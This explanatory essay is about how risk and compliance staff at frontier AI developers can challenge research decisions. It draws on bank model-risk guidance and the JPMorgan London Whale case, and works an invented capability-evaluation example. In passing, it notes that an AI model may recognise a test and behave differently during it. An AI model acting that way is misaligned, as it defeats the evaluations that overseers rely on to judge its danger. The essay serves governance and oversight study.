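# Effective challenge at frontier AI developers when risk reviewers lack research expertise

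## Who reviews an AI developer's decisions, and what the reviewers may not know

Companies that take large risks usually have separate staff review them. At a bank, for example, a risk department with its own chief reviews what the traders hold. US bank regulators ask such reviewers for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by objective, informed people who can find a flaw and get it changed. Frontier AI developers, the few companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models, need something similar. Before they train or release a model, somebody has to judge whether it could help a user attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and whether its protections would prevent this. The people best placed to judge are mostly the researchers who built the model, but their decisions are the ones under review. Risk and compliance staff can be independent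 of those researchers, but it is much less clear whether they can tell when the researchers are wrong.

### The three lines model

Most large companies arrange these checks using the three lines model, which many people still call the "three lines of defence". Its origins are obscure, but Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found a similar approach in a 1999 paper from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and dates the model's rise to the years after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the most widely used version. In a late 2025 survey reported in the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, 72% of 3,235 audit and risk professionals said their organisation used the model to divide work between the second and third lines.

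The first line is the people who take the risk and manage it day to day. At an AI developer, that would include the research team that trains and tests a new model. The second line is the risk management and compliance staff who support the first line, monitor it and question its decisions. For example, a risk team might read the test results and ask whether they justify a release. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. An internal auditor might review the files on the last five releases to see whether the risk team got the test results before each launch.

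The lines are less distinct in real companies. Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, drew on 17 weeks of observation inside London financial firms and found that first-line staff never called themselves that and often did not know what the term meant. Schuett puts lawyers in the second line if they only advise and in the first if they make decisions.

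The second line is also less independent than its job suggests. In its 2020 text, the IIA described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because their advice is part of how management makes decisions. Only internal audit has independence from management as a defining feature. The IIA replaced that text in July 2026 (*Statements of Position*), but *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure survived and the second line still supplies expertise, monitoring and challenge. A chief risk officer at an AI developer may have direct access to the board and still work for the same chief executive as the head of research.

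### The decisions under review

The earliest decision a second line at an AI developer could question is whether to start a training run or continue one that is under way. In a recent example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in November 2026 that the company had put off training its next model, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei wrote that the company now required a higher standard than it had met at the time. A risk officer with no research background could ask what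 that standard is and what result in January would show that the company had reached it, but would find it harder to judge the answer.

The next decision is whether to use a new model internally. A developer's staff can use it for code and experiments long before any customer sees it, often with access to company systems, so the model can do damage without being released. The developer then decides whether to release the model, which includes judging whether the safeguards are sufficient, for example whether the filters will stop a determined user or the monitoring will detect one.

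Developers usually tie these decisions to a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Applying the policy requires capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. Much of the second line's work is therefore deciding whether to believe a test result.

### Not knowing, and not seeing

Interpreting such a result well takes frontier research expertise, meaning a working knowledge of how researchers train the most capable models, test them and make them fail. Some of this knowledge is in published papers, but much of it is practical judgment, such as knowing that an odd dip in a training curve is probably a bug, how far a score moves when the model gets better tools, and which kinds of safeguard look solid but can be broken in a few hours. People mostly learn this by doing the work, and few employers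 have the unreleased models and large amounts of computing power it requires.

Risk, legal and compliance staff have different training and experience from researchers. They know how to read a statute, design a control, trace who approved what and notice when a deadline has distorted a process. Researchers often lack these skills, but risk, legal and compliance staff have not watched a model fail a test for a trivial reason. The job market makes it harder to hire reviewers with that experience. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, observed that first-line staff in banks were still paid considerably more than second-line staff and were more senior, and asked how a bank could entice highly qualified people to move to the second line. AI developers probably find this even harder, since anyone who can find the flaw in a frontier evaluation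 can also get a job running one.

The three lines model, as Schuett describes it, assumes that the second line brings expertise the first line lacks, such as legal and ethical knowledge and the ability to evaluate dangerous capabilities. This is plausible for the law, but first-line researchers tend to be the ones who know about evaluations. Banks also seem to be moving toward having the first line test AI models. Risk.net's topic page *Three lines of defence* carries a report that banks' own model managers expect the first line to take charge of this testing.

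A reviewer's lack of expertise is easy to confuse with a lack of information. A reviewer with a knowledge gap might have every test log and still be unable to see what is wrong. There is a disclosure gap when a reviewer could spot the fault quickly but receives only a short summary that leaves it out. Schuett, citing Zhivitskaya, warns that a second line might not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show.

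Reviewers can lack information even when nobody lies to them. Zhivitskaya studied the staff who turn a financial firm's raw data into reports for its directors, and found that they "filter, abridge, and edit" what they pass up, which limits what the directors see. The staff have little choice, since no director can read the raw data. Sitting closer to the work helps reviewers, up to a point. At one investment bank in the thesis, the central risk managers were supposed to spend part of every week on the trading floor, but most of those interviewed said they did not always find the time. A reviewer who spends too much time with the traders may also start to find their habits normal.

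The remedies also differ. Hiring and training narrow the knowledge gap, while rights of access narrow the disclosure gap. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles for AI legislation from Amodei's November essay, including embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Such access would let evaluators see raw results but would not give them the expertise to interpret those results.

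These gaps make each other worse, since a reviewer who does not know the subject does not know which file to ask for. In *Blurred lines*, Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor (2020) interviewed nine first-line and ten second-line staff in financial services and reported that an "asymmetry of knowledge" between the lines was part of what made independent risk management hard to maintain. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this problem is, but financial services staff had noticed it well before AI developers had significant risk teams.

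### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can break into a simulated company network in 20% of attempts. The research team runs the test and reports that the model succeeds in 12% of single attempts. The team recommends release with the existing safeguards because the result is below the threshold.

A careful generalist should object to this, because an attacker can try more than once. Each attempt fails with probability 0.88, so ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.88^10, or about 0.28. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 72%. Even two attempts bring it to 23%, which is already above the threshold. Raising this objection takes no knowledge of AI, only school probability and the habit of asking what the 12% is a percentage of.

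The same reviewer could ask how many attempts the figure is based on. Three successes in 25 attempts is 12%, but with so few attempts a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 30%, which includes the 20% threshold. The reviewer could also ask whether the threshold was meant per attempt or per attacker, and whether anyone changed it after the results came in, which is a question compliance staff are good at asking.

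All of this depends on the memo including the words "single attempts". If it gives only "success rate: 12%", it omits the clue the reviewer needs, though a persistent reviewer would ask about attempts anyway.

The 72% assumes independent attempts with the same 12% chance each time, which is reasonable if the team ran one task repeatedly. But the 12% might be an average across a hundred different networks. If the model breaks into twelve of them every time and the other eighty-eight never, ten attempts per network still yield 12%. If it succeeds 24% of the time on half of the networks and never on the rest, ten attempts yield about 47%. For an average across tasks, 72% is the most that ten independent attempts could produce. A generalist who cites 72% may therefore be wrong, but researchers may be too quick to dismiss the figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure can beat ten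 independent tries. A reviewer with solid statistics could see that the answer depends on the results for each network, and someone who has run these tests would have a fair idea of those results before seeing them.

Experience counts most in checking the 12% figure itself, which everyone has so far taken as given. The figure depends on elicitation, the effort the testers made to draw out the model's best performance. Suppose 12 of 100 attempts succeeded. An experienced tester reads the transcripts of the 88 failures and finds that in 25 of them the model refused the task or a software tool crashed. Rewording the request stops the refusals, and fixing the tool stops the crashes. If those 25 attempts would otherwise have succeeded as often as the other 75, the true rate is 12 in 75, or 16%. The tester then gives the model better tools and more time, and its success rate rises to 25%. The model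 has now crossed the threshold on single attempts, even without the argument about ten tries.

A generalist reviewer can easily learn to ask whether the researchers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. But the researchers would say yes, quite possibly in good faith, and the generalist would find no evidence in the memo to the contrary. A risk team can partly address this by requiring every report to give the number of attempts, the tools, the refusals and a sample of failed transcripts. Over time, this would turn some of the testers' expertise into procedure, but someone with that expertise has to write the procedure and keep updating it as models and attacks change.

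### What happened in banks

Arndorfer and Minto examined the three lines model after a run of banking scandals and named four weaknesses. Pay in the first line rewarded revenue over control. Second-line staff were too close to the business and came to share its views. They also often lacked the skills to challenge it, for instance when checking the complex models banks use to estimate losses. Internal auditors could misjudge where the risks were, or report them too late. At UBS, they found control weaknesses on the desk trading US mortgage derivatives but took months to finalise the report.

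Arndorfer and Minto illustrate weak skills with Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale who held unauthorised positions for more than a year. The control departments noticed irregularities and launched multiple inquiries, but nobody challenged Kerviel's untruthful replies forcefully enough. That looks like both gaps at once, as Kerviel was hiding the facts and the reviewers did not see through his explanations. The reviewers may also have lacked rank. A UK parliamentary commission, which Zhivitskaya quotes, concluded in 2013 that risk, compliance and audit officers "lacked the status to challenge front-line staff effectively", a problem that more training would not have fixed. Because Arndorfer and Minto started from failures, their paper shows how the model breaks down but does not estimate how often.

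Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often the three lines model works, either. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether it helps organisations meet their risk objectives and found none. The nearest evidence covered only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. In the IIA's 2025 survey, 90% of respondents reported some benefit from coordination between the second and third lines, but these were audit and risk professionals rating their own arrangements. Schuett suggests that studies are lacking because researchers cannot run randomised trials on company structures and every company implements the model differently. Schuett still thinks the model could work at AI developers, but concedes that the case rests on plausibility and that findings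 from other industries might not carry over to companies built around research.

That leaves cases from two banks, NASA, OpenAI and Anthropic in which reviewers faced people who knew the work better than they did. The question in each case is whether the reviewers could still get a bad decision changed and, if not, whether more authority or fuller access would have been enough without someone on their side who had done the work.

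## The US bank guidance on effective challenge, 2011 to 2026

US bank regulators defined effective challenge in April 2011, in guidance on the quantitative models that banks use to forecast losses, price securities and decide how much capital to hold. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance as a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted nearly the same text in 2017. All three agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026, so it no longer applies to any bank, but it describes what reviewers need in more detail than its replacement does.

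A bank model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a forecast of mortgage losses. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes two ways such a model can do harm. It may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for something it cannot do. For example, a model built on ten years of rising house prices might forecast losses well while prices keep rising but badly in a crash.

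### Incentives, competence and influence

The Federal Reserve says the "objective, informed parties" who challenge a model must also "produce appropriate changes", so a reviewer whose correct memo everybody ignores has not provided effective challenge. The regulators say effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

According to the FDIC's 2017 version of the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, reviewers have stronger incentives to raise flaws when they are separate from developers and when pay and company culture support challenge. For example, a bank could base a reviewer's bonus on the quality of the reviews rather than the number of models approved.

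Separation was a means to this end. The FDIC wanted banks to judge independence by reviewers' actions and the results. It accepted that developers might be the best people to do some of the checking, provided someone independent reviewed their work critically and ran further checks. It was warier of relying on a model's users. They do find faults, but a trader is less likely to question a model that makes the trading desk look safe.

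Competence meant technical knowledge and modelling skill. Reviewers also needed to know the business that used the model, since a method that suits credit cards may not suit shipping loans. They could learn from the developer but not rely on the developer alone. Even internal auditors had to understand the relevant modelling concepts. The agencies never suggested that independence could make up for a reviewer's lack of skill.

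Influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and backing from senior management. Reviewers needed the right to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and a manager with enough standing to get problems fixed. The FDIC proposed testing influence by whether the bank had a record of changing models, or how it used them, because of what reviewers found. A committee at an AI developer that had reviewed forty releases and altered none would do badly on this test, though all forty may have been fine.

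The guidance did not ensure good reviews. JPMorgan's reviewers approved a flawed risk model in early 2012, less than a year after regulators published the guidance.

### How a bank validates a model

Banks put effective challenge into practice mainly through validation, in which people other than the developers check that a bank's model works as intended and find where it fails. The guidance divides validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

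Suppose a bank has built a model that forecasts mortgage losses from unemployment and house prices. Before the bank uses the model, the validator starts by checking its conceptual soundness. The validator asks why the developers chose those two variables, whether the data resembles the bank's own borrowers, and how the method compares with the alternatives. The validator also reruns the model with different inputs. If raising unemployment from 5% to 5.5% doubles the forecast losses, the model is probably unstable. Extreme inputs, such as a 40% fall in house prices, show where the forecasts stop making sense.

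Ongoing monitoring begins once the bank is using the model. The validator checks that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval, and compares the model's forecasts with those of another model. The FDIC warned against taking too much comfort from a close match, presumably because two models can share a mistake. If loan officers often override the model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs revision.

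Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. One form, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period whose data the developers did not use to build the model. The FDIC's example is value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a trading desk could lose. If a desk's one-day VaR is $10 million at the 99% level, the desk should lose more than $10 million on about one day in a hundred, or two or three days in a 250-day trading year. Ten such days would indicate a problem, because an accurate model would have ten or more in only about one year in 4,000, assuming that the days are independent. The FDIC also told banks to check whether these losses cluster in time.

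The validator in this example does not need to know why the model is wrong. The developers may know far more mathematics and have a good answer to every question about the design, but they still have to explain the ten days. Back-testing therefore lets a less expert reviewer win an argument with a more expert developer. Somebody still needs the expertise to choose the right statistical test and work out what to fix, but a bank's reviewers can sometimes manage with less of it.

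### When a bank model cannot be fully checked

When a bank could not do all of this because the product was new or data was limited, the FDIC wanted it to record the gap, tell senior management and the model's users, and add other controls to compensate. The bank could limit what it used the model for, monitor it more closely or combine it with other methods. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If the model was too flawed to fix, the bank was supposed to reject it.

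Banks could also be deliberately conservative, for instance by adding a margin to forecast losses or by holding extra capital. The regulators approved of this but had concerns. Picking an extreme point on a distribution is not conservative if the distribution is wrong. A margin can become an excuse not to improve the model, and if it is too large, users start to discount the results. Banks therefore had to define and measure how conservative they were.

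The same problem would come up at an AI developer. In the earlier invented example, a cautious developer might halve the 20% threshold to 10%, and the reported 12% would then trigger stronger safeguards. But if poor tools had held the score down to 5% when a well-equipped attacker could reach 40%, halving the threshold would not help, and it might make the team feel safer. Choosing a sensible margin takes some idea of how wrong the test could be, which is largely a question for people who have run such tests.

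### Why the three conditions multiply

The agencies wrote only that effective challenge depends on a "combination" of incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has to find a flaw, raise it and get it fixed. These steps correspond roughly to competence, incentives and influence, respectively. Failing at any step leaves the flaw in place, so the chance of success is the chance of finding the flaw, times the chance of raising it once found, times the chance of getting it fixed once raised.

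With invented numbers, a generalist who has strong backing and an expert who has little do about equally well:

| Reviewer | Finds the flaw | Raises it | Gets it changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist with backing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Expert without backing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Expert with backing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Out of 100 serious flaws, the generalist finds 20, raises 18 and gets 16 fixed. The expert finds 80 but raises only 40, perhaps because the people who made the mistakes also decide on promotions, and gets 16 fixed.

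A board would see the generalist win nearly every argument and the expert lose 24 out of 40. If it counted objections and changes, it might conclude that the generalist's department was working well, because the 80 flaws the generalist missed appear in no report. The FDIC's test, a record of models that changed because of validation, has the same weakness, since it is good evidence of influence but little evidence of competence.

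Giving the generalist more authority achieves little, because even a reviewer who always speaks up and always gets flaws fixed can fix only the 20 flaws found. Doubling the generalist's skill from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the share of flaws fixed to 0.32. For the expert, backing matters most. Raising the chance that a flaw the expert raises gets fixed from 0.4 to 0.9 increases the share fixed from 0.16 to 0.36, and making it safe to speak up as well increases it to 0.65.

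A company could also employ both an expert and a generalist. If they work separately and find flaws independently, at least one of them gets a given flaw fixed about 30% of the time, since 1 − (0.84 × 0.84) is roughly 0.30. If the expert tells the generalist about every flaw and the generalist takes it to management, the flaw is fixed 65% of the time. If the expert passes on only half of the flaws, the rate is about 32%. Most of the benefit of pairing them therefore depends on how freely the expert talks to the risk department.

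The three numbers affect one another, although the multiplication treats them as fixed. For example, false alarms can reduce influence. Suppose 10 of 100 decisions contain a serious flaw. The generalist catches 2 of these and wrongly objects to 10% of the 90 sound decisions, so only 2 of the generalist's 11 objections are right. The expert catches 8 and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound decisions, so nearly two-thirds of the expert's objections are right. Executives who track these results would reasonably start to ignore the generalist, whose influence would then fall below 0.9. An expert whom management keeps overruling may also stop raising concerns.

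### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, assigns effective challenge to "objective experts" instead of "informed parties". The agencies want these experts to have appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Independence has replaced incentives in this list, and the passage no longer mentions pay or culture.

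The agencies also wrote that good validation depends on a rigorous and effective review, not on how a bank organises its risk department. The old text already leaned this way, since it told banks to judge independence by results. Still, the change matters for AI developers choosing reviewers. By this standard, a separate compliance department that cannot follow the evidence provides little challenge, whereas a skilled researcher from another team might provide a lot if they stay objective. The new text gives less guidance on keeping reviewers objective. It mentions that development and validation groups may have conflicting incentives and recommends clear accountability.

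In other respects the agencies loosened their demands. The 2011 guidance uses "should" often, while the new guidance mostly describes "sound practice". For example, banks now "generally consider" whether to adjust or rebuild a model that performs badly. The Federal Reserve also gives an "urgent business need" as a reason to use a model before validation is complete, with limits or closer monitoring. The 2011 guidance also allowed temporary exceptions, but called for controls on them, such as a timeline for finishing validation. An AI developer could nearly always claim an urgent business need when a competitor was about to release a similar model.

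A bank will not face "supervisory criticism" for failing to follow the new guidance, but a footnote specifies that regulators may still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) accordingly states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The change probably still reduces bank reviewers' influence, because a validator's warning to a reluctant trading desk that examiners would object now carries less weight.

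The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC had already told small banks that they did not have to validate their models every year, and described this as the first step in a broader review, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The agencies called them "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to work out suitable controls under their own risk practices. Other kinds of AI remain covered. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece from June 2026, reports that most commentators took the exclusion to mean that regulators were stepping back. The piece instead attributes the exclusion to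 the technology changing too fast for any fixed framework.

The OCC said in April that the three agencies would soon issue a request for information (a formal call for comments) on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, although regulators were by then asking banks about AI privately. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026.

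The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the agency's own framework for its examiners on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI, and the framework deals with ordinary uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more damage, however simple or sophisticated the technology. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, adds that some of the model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems, that banks may adapt how independent the checks are, and that the framework creates no new requirements. The framework covers banks that use AI, so it places no duties on the companies that train it.

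Regulators in the UK and Canada have kept more formal structure. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, published in 2023, sets out five principles for managing model risk. One is independent validation, and the regulator expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a new version of its Guideline E-23 in 2025. The new version is due to take effect in May 2027 and expressly counts AI and machine learning methods as models.

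### From bank models to AI models

Bank guidance applies least well to AI developers in the parts that let a reviewer do without expertise.

A validator can often rebuild a bank model from its documentation and data, run the copy on an ordinary computer and compare its results with the original's. Reviewers can't do this with a frontier training run, because it uses so much computing power that no developer would pay to repeat it just to check the result. A reviewer could ask for experiments on smaller models instead, but it is a hard research question whether a small model's behaviour predicts a large one's, so the reviewer would end up relying on the researchers again.

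Back-testing is harder still, because a trading desk produces a new result every day, but a developer cannot release a model and wait to see whether it causes a catastrophe. A few years without a catastrophe would also show little. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same each year, five safe years would rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 45%, because a 45% risk still leaves a 5% chance of five safe years in a row. Showing in this way that the annual risk was below 1% would take almost 300 safe years. The models also change every few months, so most of that record would be about systems no longer in use.

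Banks have a milder version of this difficulty with forecasts that run many years ahead. The FDIC told them to add "early warning" measures that start soon after a model goes into use. An AI developer could do something similar with smaller failures. Before a release, the research team might write down that a skilled attacker would need at least 40 hours to get past the filters. If someone does it in three hours, a reviewer with no research background can see that the forecast was wrong and ask what else the team was overconfident about. A team could also predict how much a model's test scores will rise after outsiders have worked with it for six months. A good record on such forecasts would be only partly reassuring, because a team that is right about filters could still be wrong about pathogens.

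At an AI developer, a capability evaluation resembles a bank model much more closely than the AI model does. A bank model produces an estimate, whereas an AI model produces text and actions. A capability evaluation uses test results to estimate how dangerous the AI model is, and it can go wrong in the two ways that the Federal Reserve described, by containing errors or by being used for a purpose it does not suit. A reviewer can also repeat an evaluation, unlike a training run. A risk team could have someone rerun the test with different wording, more attempts or better tools to see how much the score changes, as a bank's validator does by varying unemployment and house prices. It could also check that the researchers tested the same version of the model that they plan to release, which takes care more than expertise. This makes release decisions easier to challenge than training decisions,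 which come before there is a finished model to test. One complication is that an AI model, unlike a mortgage model, may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

A lack of research expertise hurts reviewers most when they assess conceptual soundness. Bank validators were supposed to check a model's design against published research and sound industry practice. But much frontier AI practice is unpublished, and no accepted theory predicts from an AI model's design what it will be able to do. A reviewer who doubts the research team's judgment therefore has little to compare it with except the judgment of other researchers.

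Outside experts can supply some of that judgment, as they do at banks. But the FDIC expected a bank that hired them to have someone inside who could understand and evaluate their results. An AI developer's risk team with no research experience would struggle to do this, and would have no good way to tell who was right if outside testers and the developer's own researchers disagreed about an evaluation.

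The fallbacks carry over to AI developers more easily. A developer that cannot fully check a model can release it only to vetted customers, limit which tools it can use or monitor it more closely. Imposing these limits depends more on authority than on insight into the model. Deciding when to lift them is harder and raises the same questions about evidence. Extra capital does not carry over, because it works for a bank when the harm is mostly financial, and no reserve could make up for a released pathogen.

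## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss and the review of its risk model

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders worked in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. One held such large positions that other traders called him the London Whale. The 2011 guidance on effective challenge was already in force. Even so, before most of the losses, a team of specialists elsewhere in the bank approved a new risk model that roughly halved the office's reported risk.

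Most of the detail comes from two long investigations. The bank's own Management Task Force, led by the senior executive Michael Cavanagh, reported in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had the bank's emails and recordings of traders' phone calls, published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* two months later. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, dismissed the bank's report as an inside job, noting that its views of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached. That is a good reason to distrust the Task Force on who was to blame at the top, but a weaker reason to distrust its account of the model review, because that account embarrasses the bank.

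### A breached limit and a new model

JPMorgan limited the office's value at risk (VaR) to $95 million. The bank measured VaR at the 95% level, so at that limit the office could expect to lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in twenty.

The office exceeded its limit in mid-January 2012, and its positions pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Executives temporarily raised the limits to $105 million for the office and $140 million for the bank instead of having the office cut its positions. Dimon approved the bank's increase by email. The Senate investigators found that the office was meanwhile telling colleagues that an improved model would soon cut its VaR by 44%, to $57 million.

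Work on that model had begun in 2011, before the breach. The traders thought the existing model overstated their risk, and new international capital rules gave the bank another reason to replace it. The developer was a quantitative specialist in the office who, according to the Task Force, had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than the office provided.

The bank's Model Review Group, a central team of quantitative specialists, approved the model on 30 January. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, well below the old limit, although the traders had not halved their positions. Senate investigators calculated that the portfolio's net size, measured by the face value of the debt its contracts covered, grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year.

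By the end of March the portfolio's reported losses had reached about $719 million. Newspapers wrote about the trades on 6 April, and on 10 April, the next trading day in London, the portfolio lost roughly $400 million. A month later the bank went back to the old model and disclosed that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $129 million, not the $67 million it had published in April.

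The new model did not cause the loss, and a correct VaR would not have predicted it. VaR estimates losses on fairly ordinary days, and JPMorgan held so much of this market that selling would have pushed prices against it. However, under the old model the office would have stayed over its limit, and executives would have had to choose between cutting the positions and raising the limit again.

### What the Model Review Group checked

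The reviewers focused on the model's method and on test results that the office supplied. Their back-testing covered only some of the trading days in a two-month period. The developer told them that the office lacked the older position data needed for a longer test. The Task Force found that neither the Model Review Group nor the office's risk staff had objected.

A short test can miss a large error in a VaR model. Suppose a mistake halves a 95% VaR and daily results follow a normal distribution. Losses will then exceed the VaR on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. Over a 250-day year, that is about 51 days instead of 12 or 13, which would be hard to overlook. Over 20 days, it is about four instead of one, and there is roughly a 19% chance of seeing two or fewer, which would look acceptable.

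The reviewers also did not compare the new model's results with those of the old one. According to the Task Force, they thought this unnecessary because the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate. Specialists are more likely than generalists to make this mistake. A compliance officer with no mathematical training could have asked why the reported risk was about to fall by almost half while the positions stayed the same. The office would have answered that the old model was too conservative, and the officer could have asked for the evidence. If the old model had overstated the risk that much, losses should have exceeded its VaR much less often than one day in twenty.

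The reviewers did find one serious weakness. The office ran the model through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The Model Review Group described this process as "error prone" and "not easily scalable", and approved the model subject to an action plan for the office to automate the calculation. But the Task Force found that the group had no basis for thinking the office could do this on the planned timetable. Nobody from the group or from the office's risk staff checked afterwards whether the office had automated the calculation, and it went on using the spreadsheets.

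The bank could have kept the old model's limit in force until the automation was finished, which would have given the office a reason to finish it. Instead, the office got the lower VaR immediately and lost nothing by leaving the automation unfinished.

The Task Force connected these lapses to pressure from the office, which was over its limit and wanted the new model quickly. It found "some evidence" that the Model Review Group had sped up its work as a result, and thought that the group may have been readier to overlook operational flaws. The reviewers might have approved the model without any pressure, but it would have been hard for them to ask for another two months of testing when executives had already raised the limits in expectation of an approval.

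### The formula error

After the losses, the bank found an error in one of the spreadsheets. To estimate market volatility, the model used the relative daily change in certain rates, including hazard rates, which express a company's likelihood of default as inferred from market prices. The developer had meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum.

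If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the relative change is 10/105, or about 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives only about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the error halved every change that passed through the formula and made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) presented the spreadsheet error as an example of a very common problem. Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, says it is disputed whether the error was deliberate, but the Task Force treated it as a mistake.

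The Task Force thought that the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but it could not say how much lower the VaR was as a result, because the formula may not have affected every instrument. The change of method probably also accounts for some of the VaR's fall from $132 million to $66 million.

The Task Force also could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet. If it was there during the review, a longer back-test would probably have exposed it. If someone introduced it later, testing before approval could not have caught it, and the bank would have needed to keep checking the spreadsheets while they were in use.

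Finding the error took no advanced mathematics. A reviewer could have entered 100 and 110 and checked the spreadsheet's answer with a calculator. But the reviewer would have needed access to the working spreadsheet and time to go through it cell by cell. They would also have needed a reason to look, because the incorrect answer, 4.8%, looks as plausible as the correct one, 9.5%. An AI developer's capability evaluation could have a similar error in the script that scores the attempts. Someone who knows no machine learning could catch it by scoring a few attempts by hand.

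### The office's own risk officers

The Chief Investment Office had its own risk staff, who were supposed to question the traders every day. The Task Force found that the team was understaffed and that some of its members lacked the necessary skills. The office's chief risk officer took over in January 2012 after a strategy job in the same office. He had little background in risk management and was still learning the role while the traders built the positions that lost money.

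The team's standing was also poor. The Task Force reported that at least some of the risk managers did not feel independent enough of the business to ask hard questions, criticise trading strategies or take their concerns to the bank's central risk department. The office's risk committee met only three times in 2011, and nobody from outside the office regularly attended. During the model review, the risk staff acted more like future users of the model than its reviewers. They needed a daily VaR figure, and the new model would produce one within the limit.

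The office also breached its other limits. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. One limit capped how much the portfolio could gain or lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The office exceeded it by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in April. Risk staff recorded the breaches and passed on notices, but mostly argued that the measure was a poor guide to this portfolio and said they were working on a better one.

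They may have been right about the measure. It added together positions that behaved differently, and the Task Force itself concluded that the office's limits were not detailed enough. But a bank that finds a limit faulty should replace it quickly and keep the positions from growing in the meantime. Credit Suisse's risk staff similarly tolerated breaches before the bank's 2021 loss on the investment firm Archegos.

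The most striking warning came from a different calculation, the comprehensive risk measure, which estimates how much a portfolio might lose in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. In early 2012 it gave a figure of $6.3 billion for these trades. In an email found by Senate investigators, the office's senior market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The eventual loss was almost the same as the estimate, though this was partly luck because the measure does not forecast losses for the actual year. The officer had some reason for suspicion because the figure was two to three times higher than earlier ones. But the traders had been adding to their positions, and a risk officer might have asked whether that explained the increase before rejecting the number.

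### The bank's explanation and the Senate's

According to the Task Force, the traders followed a bad strategy, their managers did not understand or report it properly, and the bank had not strengthened its oversight as the portfolio became larger and more complex. The Task Force accepted that the office sincerely believed the old VaR model was too conservative, and it attributed the new model's flaws to inadequate resources and a poor review. It also said Dimon could have done more to test what he was told. JPMorgan Chase told investors that many of the changes the Federal Reserve and the OCC ordered in January 2013 were consistent with the recommendations of its own reviews.

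The Senate investigators thought the bank had disregarded its risks. They argued that when a measure showed too much risk, staff disputed or redesigned the measure instead of reducing the positions. They concluded that the traders had hidden about $660 million of losses by valuing their positions too favourably, and that the bank had misinformed regulators and investors. They also criticised the OCC, which had received reports of the breach and the new model but did not follow them up.

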